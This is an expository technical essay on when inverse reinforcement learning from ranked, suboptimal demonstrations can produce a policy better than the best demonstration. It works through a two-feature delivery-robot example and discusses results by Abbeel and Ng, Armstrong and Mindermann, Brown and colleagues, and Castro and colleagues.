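# When Can a Reward Learned from Ranked, Suboptimal Demonstrations Produce a Policy Better Than the Best Demonstration?

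## What does it mean for a learned reward to beat its demonstrations?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function, which scores every situation an agent can get into, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL suits tasks where nobody can confidently write that function. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving, where a driver balances speed against following distance, distance from the kerb and pedestrians, and a dislike of changing lanes too often. Showing a learner how to drive is much easier than stating the right weights for these factors, which Abbeel and Ng remarked they could not do even though they could drive competently.

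The learner receives demonstrations, which are recordings of a demonstrator (a person or a program) attempting the task, stored as sequences of states and actions. Demonstrators are often not very good. A person steering a robot arm by remote control may lack the timing for the job but know exactly what a good job would look like. If the learner could work out what its demonstrator was trying to do, it might do it better. Whether it can count on doing better depends on what else it knows.

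### Policies, rewards and returns

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Brown (2020), in *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of chess, where the states are positions, the actions are legal moves, and the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. A policy π fully specifies an agent's behavior by giving a probability distribution over actions for each state.

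The return of a policy is the total reward it can expect to collect:

J(π | R) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

Here s₀, s₁, s₂, … are the states the agent visits, and E is the average over randomness in the environment and the policy. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its value, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10 instead of infinity. If the task ends after a fixed number of steps, the sum is finite even with γ = 1. A single recorded trajectory also has a return, which is the same sum without the averaging.

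A policy's return, J(π | R), depends on which reward R is used to measure it. The true reward, R\*, is the one by which the policy is finally judged, and R̂ is the learner's estimate of it. A policy can do very well under R̂ and very badly under R\*. "Better than the demonstrations" always means better under R\*, which the learner never sees. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, write MDP\R for a decision process without its reward. They note that imitation methods commonly assume access to the rest of the process, so the learner can try out policies as often as it likes but receives no score for them.

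### Linear rewards and the reachable set

Most of the theory assumes that the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of features of the state:

R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

The features φ are measurements of a state, and the weights w give the value of each. In the driving example, one feature might record whether the car has just hit another, and a second whether it is in the middle lane. An engineer can choose the features by hand, or a neural network can learn them. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) allows φ to be the activations of the last layer before the output, so that w is the network's final set of weights. The assumption is therefore weaker than it looks, since φ can be an arbitrarily complicated function of the raw state. But the features must capture everything the true reward depends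 on, because no choice of w can recover information that φ leaves out.

Linearity pays for itself in one line of algebra. Put the weighted sum into the definition of return, and take w outside the expectation, which is legitimate because the weights are the same at every step:

J(π | R) = E[ Σ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ) ] = w · E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ] = w · Φ(π)

The vector Φ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, the total amount of each feature that it collects on average. (Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, call the name a "somewhat misleading" abbreviation for expected, cumulative, discounted feature values.) The return of any policy depends on only these k numbers. Two policies differ in return by w · (Φ(π₁) − Φ(π₂)), so if their feature expectations are equal, every linear reward gives them the same return. Multiplying w by a positive constant rescales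 every return without changing how policies rank, so theorists usually fix the scale by requiring the absolute values of the weights to sum to at most 1.

Suppose, for example, that a delivery robot works in episodes of fixed length, without discounting. It has two features, parcels delivered and collisions, each totalled over the episode. A policy's feature expectations are a point, (parcels, collisions), and the reachable set contains every point that some policy can achieve. Here it is the polygon with corners (0,0), (5,0), (8,2), (9,6) and (0,8). The true weights are (0.6, −0.4), so each parcel adds 0.6 to the return and each collision subtracts 0.4. The learner has three demonstrations, A, B and C, but has no access to the weights or the returns in the last column.

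| Behaviour | Parcels | Collisions | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner: parked all day | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corner: slow and careful | 5 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Corner: brisk, with the odd bump | 8 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Corner: reckless | 9 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Corner: hits things, delivers nothing | 0 | 8 | −3.2 |
| Demonstration A | 2 | 4 | −0.4 |
| Demonstration B | 3 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Demonstration C | 4 | 4 | 0.8 |

The optimum is (8,2), where the return is 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 2 = 4.0.

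The reachable set is a convex polygon, meaning that it has flat sides and contains the straight line between any two of its points. Abbeel and Ng point out that an agent can mix two policies by tossing a coin at the start of an episode and following the chosen one throughout. The mixture's feature expectations lie on the line between those of the two policies, which makes the set convex. For example, a robot that drives carefully on half its days and briskly on the other half averages (6.5, 1). Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, describe a policy by the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair. In a finite MDP these frequencies must satisfy linear equations and cannot be negative, so they fill a polytope, the equivalent of a polygon in any number of dimensions. Feature expectations are weighted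 sums of the frequencies, so the reachable set is also a polytope with flat sides.

A linear function on a polygon always reaches its maximum at a corner (sometimes along a whole edge, including its corners). Randomising among policies therefore never raises the best achievable return, as Syed and Schapire also point out. So whatever weights the robot learns, one of the five corners is a best policy under those weights. The true weights determine that policy's actual return.

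### Inferring a reward, then optimising it

IRL has two steps. The learner first infers weights ŵ from the demonstrations, then uses reinforcement learning to find a policy π̂ that maximizes ŵ · Φ(π̂). Many older algorithms alternate between the two steps, solving the whole decision problem again for each new estimate of the reward.

The obvious alternative to learning a reward is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the demonstrator, using each recorded state and action as a training example. According to Brown, Goo and Niekum, such a policy usually performs about as well as the demonstrator does on average, or slightly better if the demonstrator's mistakes are scattered roughly uniformly at random, because the copy smooths them out. A learned reward can in principle do more because it also assigns a value to behaviour that nobody has demonstrated. For example, any guess at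 w gives a value to (8,2), even though robots A, B and C never came near eight parcels.

For a long time IRL research made little use of this freedom. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), which posed the problem in its modern form, defined the task as finding a reward function given "observed, optimal behavior". If the behaviour is optimal, no policy can beat it. Ng and Russell were mainly concerned with what they called degeneracy, which means that a large set of rewards makes the same policy optimal. (A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.) From that set, they chose a reward that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from the others.

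Four years later Abbeel and Ng dropped the assumption that the expert is optimal. Their expert is trying to maximise a linear reward "without necessarily succeeding". Their algorithm looks for a policy, or a mixture of policies, whose feature expectations lie within a small distance ε of the expert's. Since return is w · Φ, the return of such a policy must be within ε of the expert's for every weight vector of the permitted size. The learner therefore does not have to identify the true weights, and Abbeel and Ng say their method may never recover them. This avoids the ambiguity, but Syed and Schapire pointed out that the guarantee is two-sided, so the apprentice can do neither much worse nor much better than the expert. Applied to the robot, the method would aim for the average of the three demonstrations, about (3, 3.7), and collect a return of about 0.33 from a set where 4.0 is possible.

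Syed and Schapire removed the upper limit by telling the learner in advance which features are good and which are bad. The learner can then find a policy that is never worse than the expert's, apart from estimation error, and is sometimes much better. This was the earliest proof in this line of work that an apprentice can surpass its demonstrator. However, the method needs the sign of every reward weight, which is much of what IRL is meant to learn.

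*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) brought rankings into IRL with an algorithm called T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation). It argued that existing IRL tied the learner to the demonstrator by seeking a reward that *justifies* the demonstrations, one under which they appear near-optimal. T-REX instead seeks a reward that *explains a ranking* of them. Someone orders the demonstrations from worst to best. A neural network assigns a reward to each state, and training adjusts it until the rewards along a higher-ranked trajectory add up to more than those along a lower-ranked one. This is an ordinary classification problem of predicting which of two stretches of behaviour came from the better demonstration. Reinforcement learning then optimises the finished reward. Even the best demonstration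 need not be good, and any strict ranking rules out the zero reward that had troubled Ng and Russell.

In video games and simulated locomotion, the resulting policies often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. The T-REX paper did not explain when to expect this, as three of its four authors, Brown, Goo and Niekum, acknowledged in their next paper. That paper introduced D-REX, a successor that generates its own rankings by adding noise to a cloned policy. The D-REX paper also gives the first general conditions for improvement stated in terms of the error in the learned reward, and argues that rankings shrink the set of rewards consistent with the data. It credits Syed and Schapire with an earlier proof for features of known sign.

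Kim and colleagues (2026) write that IRL still typically assumes a single optimal demonstrator. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *Imitating the Imperfect* that most imitation learning methods assume demonstrators are near-optimal or equally skilled. Kim and colleagues also distinguish improving performance from recovering the rewards that make the truly optimal policy optimal. The theory of ranked demonstrations gives conditions under which performance improves, but it does not guarantee that the learner recovers those rewards, and a learner can improve without recovering them.

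### Two standards of success

Brown, Goo and Niekum define success in two ways. Write D for a set of m demonstrations. A learned policy π̂ *extrapolates beyond the demonstrator* if its true return exceeds the average return of the demonstrations:

J(π̂ | R\*) > (1/m) Σ J(τ | R\*), summed over the trajectories τ in D

It *extrapolates beyond the best demonstration* if its true return exceeds the highest of them:

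J(π̂ | R\*) > max J(τ | R\*), taken over the trajectories τ in D

For the robot, the two thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.8. A policy that averages three parcels and three collisions scores 0.6, which exceeds only the first threshold.

A learner can beat the average demonstration by copying, but it can't beat the best one that way. If it identified C as the best of the three and reproduced it, it would earn 0.8, well above the average. The points that a learner can reach by mixing A, B and C form the triangle between them, and the return of a mixture is a weighted average of −0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which cannot exceed 0.8. To do better, the robot's average behavior has to fall outside the triangle. The triangle has an area of 1, while the reachable set has an area of 56. About half of the reachable set has a return above 0.8, but some of the rest is worse than any of the demonstrations.

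The second test compares an expected return with the maximum of a sample, which depends partly on luck. A mediocre demonstrator who records a thousand episodes will probably have one in which everything went right, so a policy can be better than that demonstrator on average and still fall short of the best recording. The average of the sample is steadier because it converges to the demonstrator's own expected return with more recordings. Abbeel and Ng, and Syed and Schapire, use that expected return as their standard. A guarantee about one standard doesn't necessarily apply to the other, and the best-known theorem in the D-REX paper, on how much reward error a learner can tolerate, concerns the average.

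Neither standard requires an optimal policy or the correct reward. Suppose the learned reward counts only parcels, with ŵ = (1, 0). It is wrong about collisions, but optimising it sends the robot to the reckless corner, (9,6), where the true return is 3.0, nearly four times that of the best demonstration. If the learned reward instead penalises both parcels and collisions, the robot stays parked, earns 0, and fails even the easier standard. If it penalises parcels and rewards collisions, the robot ends up at (0,8) with a true return of −3.2, well below the worst demonstration.

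Three of the five corners therefore beat every demonstration, and the other two don't beat even the average one. The learner has the polygon and the points A, B and C inside it. What other information does it need to guarantee that it chooses a policy worth more than 0.8?

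## Why are unranked suboptimal demonstrations not enough?

The recordings of A, B and C are not enough to determine that information. A learning method takes the demonstrations, the features and the task without its reward, and returns a policy. To guarantee an improvement, the policy must beat the demonstrations under every weight vector that the method's assumptions allow. Without assumptions about how the demonstrator errs, every weight vector is possible, so no method can guarantee a policy better than the best demonstration, or even better than the average one.

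A learner may still improve by luck, as the robot that counts only parcels does when it earns 3.0, but unranked demonstrations give no reason to expect this beforehand. Copying the demonstrator's feature totals and looking for a reward that makes the demonstrator optimal are two standard ways of using demonstrations, and both fail on the robot. Reversing the sign of the reward shows that every other method fails too.

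### Matching the demonstrator's features

Abbeel and Ng's apprentice earns about as much reward as the demonstrator because its feature expectations lie within a small distance ε of the demonstrator's, Φ_E. The algorithm builds up a collection of policies. In each round, it finds the reward weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy in the collection by the widest margin, then adds the best policy for those weights. When the margin falls below ε, it stops and mixes the collected policies to get as close to Φ_E as possible.

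Suppose the robot's collection starts with the parked policy, (0,0). The average demonstration, (3, 3.67), has more parcels and more collisions, so the first weights reward both, and the best policy for them is the reckless corner, (9,6). The next weights penalise parcels and reward collisions, which adds (0,8). The average demonstration now lies inside the triangle formed by these three corners, so the algorithm stops. In the mixture that matches it exactly, the robot stays parked on 11 days out of 24, drives recklessly on 8, and hits things and delivers nothing on the other 5. The mixture's true return is 0.33, the same as the average of the demonstrations.

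Abbeel and Ng also suggest that the designer could inspect the collected policies and pick an acceptable one by hand. For the robot, the designer would presumably pick the reckless policy, which beats every demonstration. But the designer would then be judging the quality of finished behaviour, which is the kind of information a ranking contains.

More demonstrations give a better estimate of Φ_E, which brings the apprentice closer to the demonstrator's performance but doesn't raise the limit on how well it can do. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang et al., 2020) shows how fast this gap can shrink when the learner doesn't know how actions change the state. With N recorded episodes of length H and |S| possible states, any learner's expected return falls short of the expert's by at least about |S|H²/N in the worst case, even if the learner can ask the expert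 what to do during training. Simple copying achieves that rate when the expert always takes the same action in the same state. As N grows, the learner's expected return approaches the expert's.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the matching requirement but changed how to satisfy it. Many mixtures of behaviour match the same feature totals, so they chose the distribution over trajectories that matches them with the fewest additional assumptions. They used it to predict the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, a task whose goal is to reproduce the drivers' behaviour. Matching again guarantees performance equal to the demonstrator's, whatever the true weights are.

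No algorithm can keep this guarantee and also do better than the demonstrator. If a policy's feature expectations differ from the demonstrator's by a nonzero d = Φ(π) − Φ_E, the policy does worse whenever the true weights point in the direction −d. A policy is therefore safe under every possible weight vector only if it matches the demonstrator's feature expectations exactly, in which case it never does better. The feature signs that Syed and Schapire supplied make improvement possible by ruling out many of the weight vectors under which a policy that differs from the demonstrator would do worse.

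### Treating the demonstrator as optimal

The older approach looks for weights under which the demonstrator's behaviour is the best possible. For the robot, no useful weights of this kind exist. The average demonstration lies in the interior of the polygon, so the robot could move its feature expectations a little way in any direction and still be inside the reachable set. Take any weights w and move a small distance δ along w itself. The return changes from w · Φ_E to

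w · (Φ_E + δw) = w · Φ_E + δ‖w‖²

which is larger unless w is zero. Every nonzero reward therefore makes some other policy better than the demonstrator. Only the zero reward makes the demonstrator optimal, and it makes everything else optimal as well. The same holds for A, B and C taken one at a time, since each of them is an interior point.

This is a known result in inverse optimisation, a field that infers the objective of an optimisation problem from an observed solution. Chan, Lee and Terekhov (2015), in *Inverse Optimization*, study linear problems, which, like the robot's, have a linear objective and a feasible set with flat sides. They require the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1, which rules out the zero vector. They prove that, if the set is bounded, no permitted weights make an interior point optimal, however close to the boundary it lies.

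Their remedy is to move the observed point to the nearest place on the boundary and take weights that make the moved point optimal. They show that these weights always point straight out through the nearest side. This makes sense when the observation is a slightly noisy record of a good solution. *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization* (2025) likewise looks for weights that make an interior point nearly optimal, when the point is expected to be close to the boundary. But that expectation assumes skilled demonstrators, and the robot's demonstrators are not skilled enough. The side nearest to (3, 3.67) in straight-line distance is the left-hand one, 3 units away, where the robot delivers no parcels. The resulting weights are (−1, 0), which penalise deliveries but not collisions. Every policy that is optimal for these weights has a true return between 0 and −3.2, so the learner does worse than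 the average demonstration.

Demonstrators on the boundary are more informative but still give no guarantee. For example, a demonstrator that drives carefully on half its days and briskly on the other half is at (6.5, 1), with a true return of 3.5. The weights that make this optimal are (0.4, −0.6). They have the right signs, but the careful and brisk policies both score 2.0 under them. The learner's true return is therefore 3.0 or 4.0, depending on how it breaks the tie.

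### Reversing the signs

Both of these failures concern particular methods. To cover all methods, suppose that the true weights are either (0.6, −0.4) or their negatives, (−0.6, 0.4), which reward collisions and penalize deliveries.

| | Return if w = (0.6, −0.4) | Return if w = (−0.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration A | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Demonstration B | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Demonstration C | 0.8 | −0.8 |
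| Average demonstration | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Best achievable | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Worst achievable | −3.2 | −4.0 |

The recordings are the same in both cases, so any method must return the same policy in both. To beat the best demonstration in the first case, the policy needs 0.6 × parcels − 0.4 × collisions to be above 0.8. In the second case, the best demonstration is A, at 0.4, and beating it requires the same quantity to be below −0.4, so no policy can beat the best demonstration in both cases. No policy can beat the average in both cases either, because the quantity would have to be both above and below 0.33.

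This holds for any demonstrations and any w, because a policy that beat the best demonstration in both cases would have to score both higher and lower than all of them under w. Randomising does not help either. A robot that tosses a coin each morning to choose between the brisk corner and (0,8) has an expected return of 0.4 in the first case and −0.4 in the second, below the best demonstration in both.

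In this example, the demonstrations look no more competent under the true weights than under the reversed ones. The average demonstration's return is 49 per cent of the way from the worst achievable return to the best under the true weights, and 51 per cent under the reversed ones.

The same pairing of a reward with its opposite also shows how much a learner can lose. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that see a reward that may be false. It measures their performance by regret, the difference between the best achievable return and the return the agent gets. Their argument can be applied to the robot. If a policy earns x under the true weights, its regret is 4.0 − x. Under the reversed weights it earns −x, and its regret is 3.2 + x. The two regrets always add up to 7.2, so at least one of them is 3.6 or more, which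 is half of the largest regret any policy can have in either case. The paper proves that, when any reward and any corruption of it are possible, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the largest possible. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar bound for regret measured as a proportion of what the agent could have gained or lost.

These are worst-case results. A learner that assigned a much higher probability to the first set of weights could reasonably choose the brisk corner, but that probability would have to come from something other than the recordings.

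### Planners and rewards

A natural objection is that nobody who wanted collisions would drive like A, B or C. This assumes that people act at least roughly in line with what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) examine this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward and p is a *planner*, a function that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. A pair fits the observed behaviour if p(R) is the policy that the person follows.

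Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that have not come up. Even with this advantage, their first theorem shows that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy when given that reward. The proof uses a planner that outputs the observed policy whatever reward it receives. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward without a restriction on the planner.

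A reversed reward can also explain the behaviour, without the contrived planner used in the proof. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward as p would treat its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), the same policy, so if (p, R) fits the behaviour, (−p, −R) does too. For example, the same driving could come from a clumsy driver who wants to deliver parcels or from one who wants collisions but plans as if they wanted the opposite.

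Sometimes both descriptions are believable. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, and only one unlikely hand would beat her, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want to win money and have worked out the odds from the cards. Or she may be fond of Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites here, yet both lead her to call. Her decision alone doesn't show which reward she has, though seeing how she reached it might.

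This ambiguity is worse than the degeneracy that concerned Ng and Russell. Watching an optimal agent in many different environments can reduce that degeneracy, because a wrong reward eventually implies the wrong action in one of them. But a pair that already reproduces the person's policy in every situation makes no wrong predictions, so further observation can't rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann then apply the bound from Everitt and colleagues to show that any policy the learner might choose has at least half of the maximum possible regret under some reward that fits the behaviour.

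Scientists face a similar problem whenever several theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not help here. They measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Any pair that fits will generate the policy when run, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three useless pairs come close to this minimum:

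- a planner that ignores its input and follows the observed policy, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that greedily takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
- the greedy pair with both signs reversed.

A learner that optimised the reward in the first pair could do anything. The reward in the second pair would make it go back to copying the demonstrator, and the reward in the third would make it avoid whatever the demonstrator did.

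Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair people would recognise as correct is considerably more complex than these, since it must specify exactly how strong each human bias is. This argument is informal and open to doubt, because the correct pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate such complicated behaviour, much as the laws of physics together with a starting state may be the shortest description of everything that follows. The argument about signs doesn't depend on this claim. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) adds only a couple of minus signs to the program, so the two pairs are about equally complex in any reasonable programming language. A preference for simplicity might therefore rule out the useless pairs but still leave the learner unable to tell whether deliveries are good or bad.

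People do make such judgements about each other constantly, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake, which they did not get from observing behaviour alone. One way to give a learner such a belief is to assume that the demonstrator is noisily rational, so that better actions are more likely than worse ones. Another is to assume a limit on how far the demonstrator can fall short of the optimum.

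### Rankings are behaviour too

It is not obvious why a ranking should reveal a reward if behaviour cannot, since putting C above B and B above A is something a person does, just like steering the robot. Armstrong and Mindermann define a policy as covering human action in all situations, including the answers a person would give when asked to compare two recordings, so their theorem applies to those answers too. Someone who wants collisions and ranks recordings backwards would produce the same list as someone who wants deliveries and ranks them correctly.

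The objection is correct, and collecting more statements does not resolve it. The essay *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* considers training a system to recognise when people lie or mislead themselves about their values. The training data would need labels for which statements were false, and those labels would also come from people, so the learner would eventually have to trust what someone says.

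A ranking is informative only if we assume that it follows true return. Under that assumption, the learner can rule out the reversed weights, −w, because they would reverse every comparison, putting A first and C last. This inference depends on the assumption about the ranking, just as early IRL depended on the assumption that demonstrations were optimal. The reason to prefer rankings must therefore be that their assumption is more likely to be true.

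*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats demonstrations and rankings as the same kind of act, which makes the two assumptions easy to compare. In both, a person picks an option c from a set, with probability proportional to exp(β × the return of c). β measures how reliably the person picks well, and in the limit of large β they always pick the best option. Someone comparing two recordings chooses between two options, so a perfectly reliable choice shows only that the chosen one is at least as good as the other. Someone giving a demonstration implicitly chooses among all possible trajectories, so a perfectly reliable demonstration is at least as good as every one of them. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same model and reaches the same conclusion about highly rational demonstrators.

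The demonstration assumption is far from true for the robot, because it requires A, B and C each to be worth 4.0 and the best of them is worth only 0.8. The ranking assumption only requires a judge to see that 0.8 is more than 0.6 and that 0.6 is more than −0.4. Whether the demonstrations are good or bad, the judge doesn't need to know what an excellent one would look like. The judge also doesn't need to be skilled at controlling the robot, which matters because, as Brown and colleagues point out, a physical impairment keeps some people from performing the task well.

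Jeon and colleagues identify another advantage of comparisons: the learner knows exactly what the options were. With a demonstration, it has to guess which trajectories the person could have produced, and a wrong guess can make it infer the wrong reward. But when the optimality assumption is true, one comparison rules out far fewer rewards than one demonstration does.

The assumption about rankings can also fail. Brown and colleagues describe ranking as potentially "tedious and error prone", and a judge who watches a video may miss a collision. Asking the same person twice, or asking a second person, will expose such carelessness, but not a bias that all the judges share or a judge who consistently ranks backwards. To dismiss the possibility of backwards ranking, the learner has to assume that people who say one outcome is better than another usually mean it. This is still a normative assumption,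 but a much weaker one than assuming that people perform the task skillfully. It is also closer to what "true reward" means when the person ranking the recordings is the person the robot works for.

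## When do rankings guarantee an improvement over the best demonstration?

Suppose that a judge orders the demonstrations by true return and makes no mistakes. Each comparison then gives the learner one inequality about the reward weights. If the judge puts demonstration j above demonstration i, then w · Φ(j) > w · Φ(i), which is the same as

w · (Φ(j) − Φ(i)) > 0

Only the difference in feature totals matters. Robot B delivers one more parcel than A and has one fewer collision, a difference of (1, −1), so putting B above A means that w₁ − w₂ > 0. C delivers one more parcel than B and has one more collision, a difference of (1, 1), so putting C above B means that w₁ + w₂ > 0. Both inequalities hold exactly when

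w₁ > |w₂|

Each weight vector can be pictured as an arrow from the origin. A comparison rules out every arrow on one side of a line through the origin at right angles to the feature difference. With more than two features, the line becomes a flat surface, and the set that one comparison leaves is called a half-space. The robot's two comparisons together leave a wedge 90 degrees wide, centred on the arrow (1, 0). In general, a ranking leaves a cone, a set that contains every positive multiple of each of its members. Comparing A with C directly adds nothing, because their feature difference, (2, 0), is the sum of the other two differences, so only comparisons between neighbours in the ranking narrow the cone.

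The wedge excludes the zero reward and the reversed weights, (−0.6, 0.4), but it includes the weights (0.6, 0.5), which treat a collision as almost as good as a delivery. These weights fit the ranking as well as the true weights do. The ranking implies that the parcel weight is positive and larger in magnitude than the collision weight, but it doesn't determine the sign of the collision weight, which Syed and Schapire's method would need.

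### What an expert's behaviour hides

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (Castro, Li and Zhang, 2019) gave an early argument for learning from rankings. Castro, Li and Zhang wrote the paper in 2011, but a conference rejected it. Castro posted it in 2019 after Daniel Brown, the first author of the T-REX paper, asked how to cite one of its propositions.

The proposition concerns an agent that makes a single choice among three actions, a, b and c, each leading to a different state. Action a is the best, and b is far worse than c. Suppose their true rewards are 1, −100 and 0, respectively. An expert always picks a. A learned reward that assigns 1 to a and 0 to both b and c also makes a the best choice, so it explains the expert's behavior perfectly even though it misses the difference of 100 between b and c. Observing the expert for longer cannot correct this error,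 because the expert never takes b or c.

In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues reuse this example as Proposition 1 and add that a ranking fixes the defect. If a judge ranks a recording of c above a recording of b, any reward that fits the ranking must assign c a higher value. They explain that this matters even though the expert already knows what to do, because the environment may change. If action a now leads where b used to lead, a learner with the superficial reward has no reason to prefer c to a disaster.

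This is an existence proof, and the best demonstration in it is already optimal, so no policy can improve on it. The ranking also doesn't determine the sizes of the rewards. A reward of 1 for a, −0.1 for b and 0 for c fits it too. Suppose the agent learns this reward and then gains a fourth action, which leads to a's state or b's state with equal probability. This action averages 0.45 under the learned reward, so it looks better than c, but its true average is −49.5, which is much worse than c.

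Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study how much of a reward can be determined from an unlimited amount of each kind of data. They find that error-free comparisons of trajectories reveal the order of their returns but not the relative sizes of the differences, which is not enough to find the best policy in an environment with chance events. Comparisons of lotteries (probability distributions over trajectories) reveal both. A complete set of these comparisons determines the reward except for its scale, its values for transitions the agent can never reach, and any adjustment that shifts the return of every trajectory by the same constant. None of these can change which policy is best in that environment.

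### Why a total ranking proves little about a short one

Proposition 2 of the D-REX paper states that a total ranking of all policies leaves no more ambiguity about the reward than knowing the optimal policy does. The paper measures this ambiguity by the volume of the set of reward weights w that the data allow, limiting the length of w so that the volume is finite.

For the robot, the optimal policy is (8,2). It is the best corner for every weight vector w between the directions (4, −1) and (2, −3), a wedge about 42 degrees wide. A total ranking of all policies, including randomised ones, leaves only one possible direction for w. For any direction d, there are two policies that differ by a small step along d, and the judge's ordering of them gives the sign of w · d. Knowing this sign for every d fixes w up to scale.

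A total ranking includes the information that the optimal policy is at least as good as each of the others, which is all that the optimal policy alone provides. It also includes comparisons among the other policies, and these extra constraints can only shrink the set of rewards that satisfy the constraints or leave it unchanged. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* shows that the set becomes strictly smaller if at least one ordering among trajectories does not already follow from the optimal demonstrations. Its proof covers complete comparisons of trajectories and assumes that such an ordering exists, which excludes environments where both kinds of data impose the same constraints.

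We can learn little from either result about a short ranking of poor demonstrations. The ranking of A, B and C leaves a 90-degree wedge, more than twice as wide as the wedge that a single optimal policy leaves. In a small gridworld in the same paper, five comparisons also left more ambiguity than five optimal demonstrations. And a learner with a total ranking of all policies would not need a reward, because it could run the top-ranked policy.

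The volume of the remaining set is also the wrong measure of whether a policy will beat the best demonstration. The robot's wedge is wide, but it is good enough for that purpose because of the direction it points.

### Choosing one reward from the cone

Reinforcement learning requires a particular reward, and Castro and colleagues choose the one that separates the ranks most widely. Their method adapts ordinal regression, which predicts an item's place in an order, such as its star rating.

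The method sorts the demonstrators into k ranks and places two thresholds, aᵣ and bᵣ, between each rank r and the next one up. Demonstrators in rank r should have returns of at most aᵣ, and those in rank r + 1 should have returns of at least bᵣ. The gap bᵣ − aᵣ is the margin between the two ranks. The method chooses the weights w and the thresholds to maximize the sum of the margins, with the length of w limited to at most 1. Without this limit, doubling the weights would double every margin. The method allows demonstrators to fall on the wrong side of a threshold but penalizes it.

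The whole search is a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem, and it uses only the demonstrators' feature totals. Unlike Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, it requires solving only one decision problem, at the end, to find a policy for the final reward.

In the robot example, with one demonstration in each rank, the two margins are w · (B − A) and w · (C − B). Their sum is w · (C − A) = 2w₁, which is largest at w = (1, 0), the centre of the wedge. The method therefore selects the reward that counts only parcels, which sends the robot to the reckless corner, where its true return is 3.0.

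Castro and colleagues tested the method on a 16-by-16 grid in which even rows give higher rewards than odd rows, although the optimal policy's behaviour doesn't reveal this. They supplied the optimal policy and three worse ones, which favoured or avoided the even rows to different degrees. Measured against the optimum, the resulting policies consistently did at least 20 per cent better than those from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. Because the demonstrations again included the optimal policy, the experiment could test whether the method recovered hidden rewards but not whether it could surpass the best demonstration.

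Castro and colleagues' other application had no optimal demonstrator. They used GPS records from taxis in Hangzhou to rank drivers by the share of the day they spent without a passenger, then took ten taxis from each of three ranks. The learned reward gave a high value to the airport, even though the best drivers spent little time there, and a low value to mountain roads where few people wait for taxis. They judged these results by whether they made sense and did not test whether a driver who followed the learned reward would find passengers sooner.

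### The exact condition

The reckless corner beats C under the true weights, but the learner does not have access to them. An improvement is guaranteed beforehand only if the policy beats C under every weight vector in the wedge. The derivation below gives an exact test for such policies when the ranking is strict and correct.

Let v = Φ(π) − Φ(best) be the difference in feature totals between a policy π and the best demonstration. Let d₁, …, dₘ be the ranked differences, one for each pair of neighbours in the ranking, each taken as the better demonstration minus the worse. A consistent reward is one with w · dᵢ > 0 for every i. The policy beats the best demonstration under every consistent reward exactly when

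v = λ₁d₁ + … + λₘdₘ, where no λᵢ is negative and at least one is positive

If v has this form, taking the dot product of both sides with w gives w · v = λ₁(w · d₁) + … + λₘ(w · dₘ). For a consistent reward, every w · dᵢ is positive, so the sum is positive and the policy is better.

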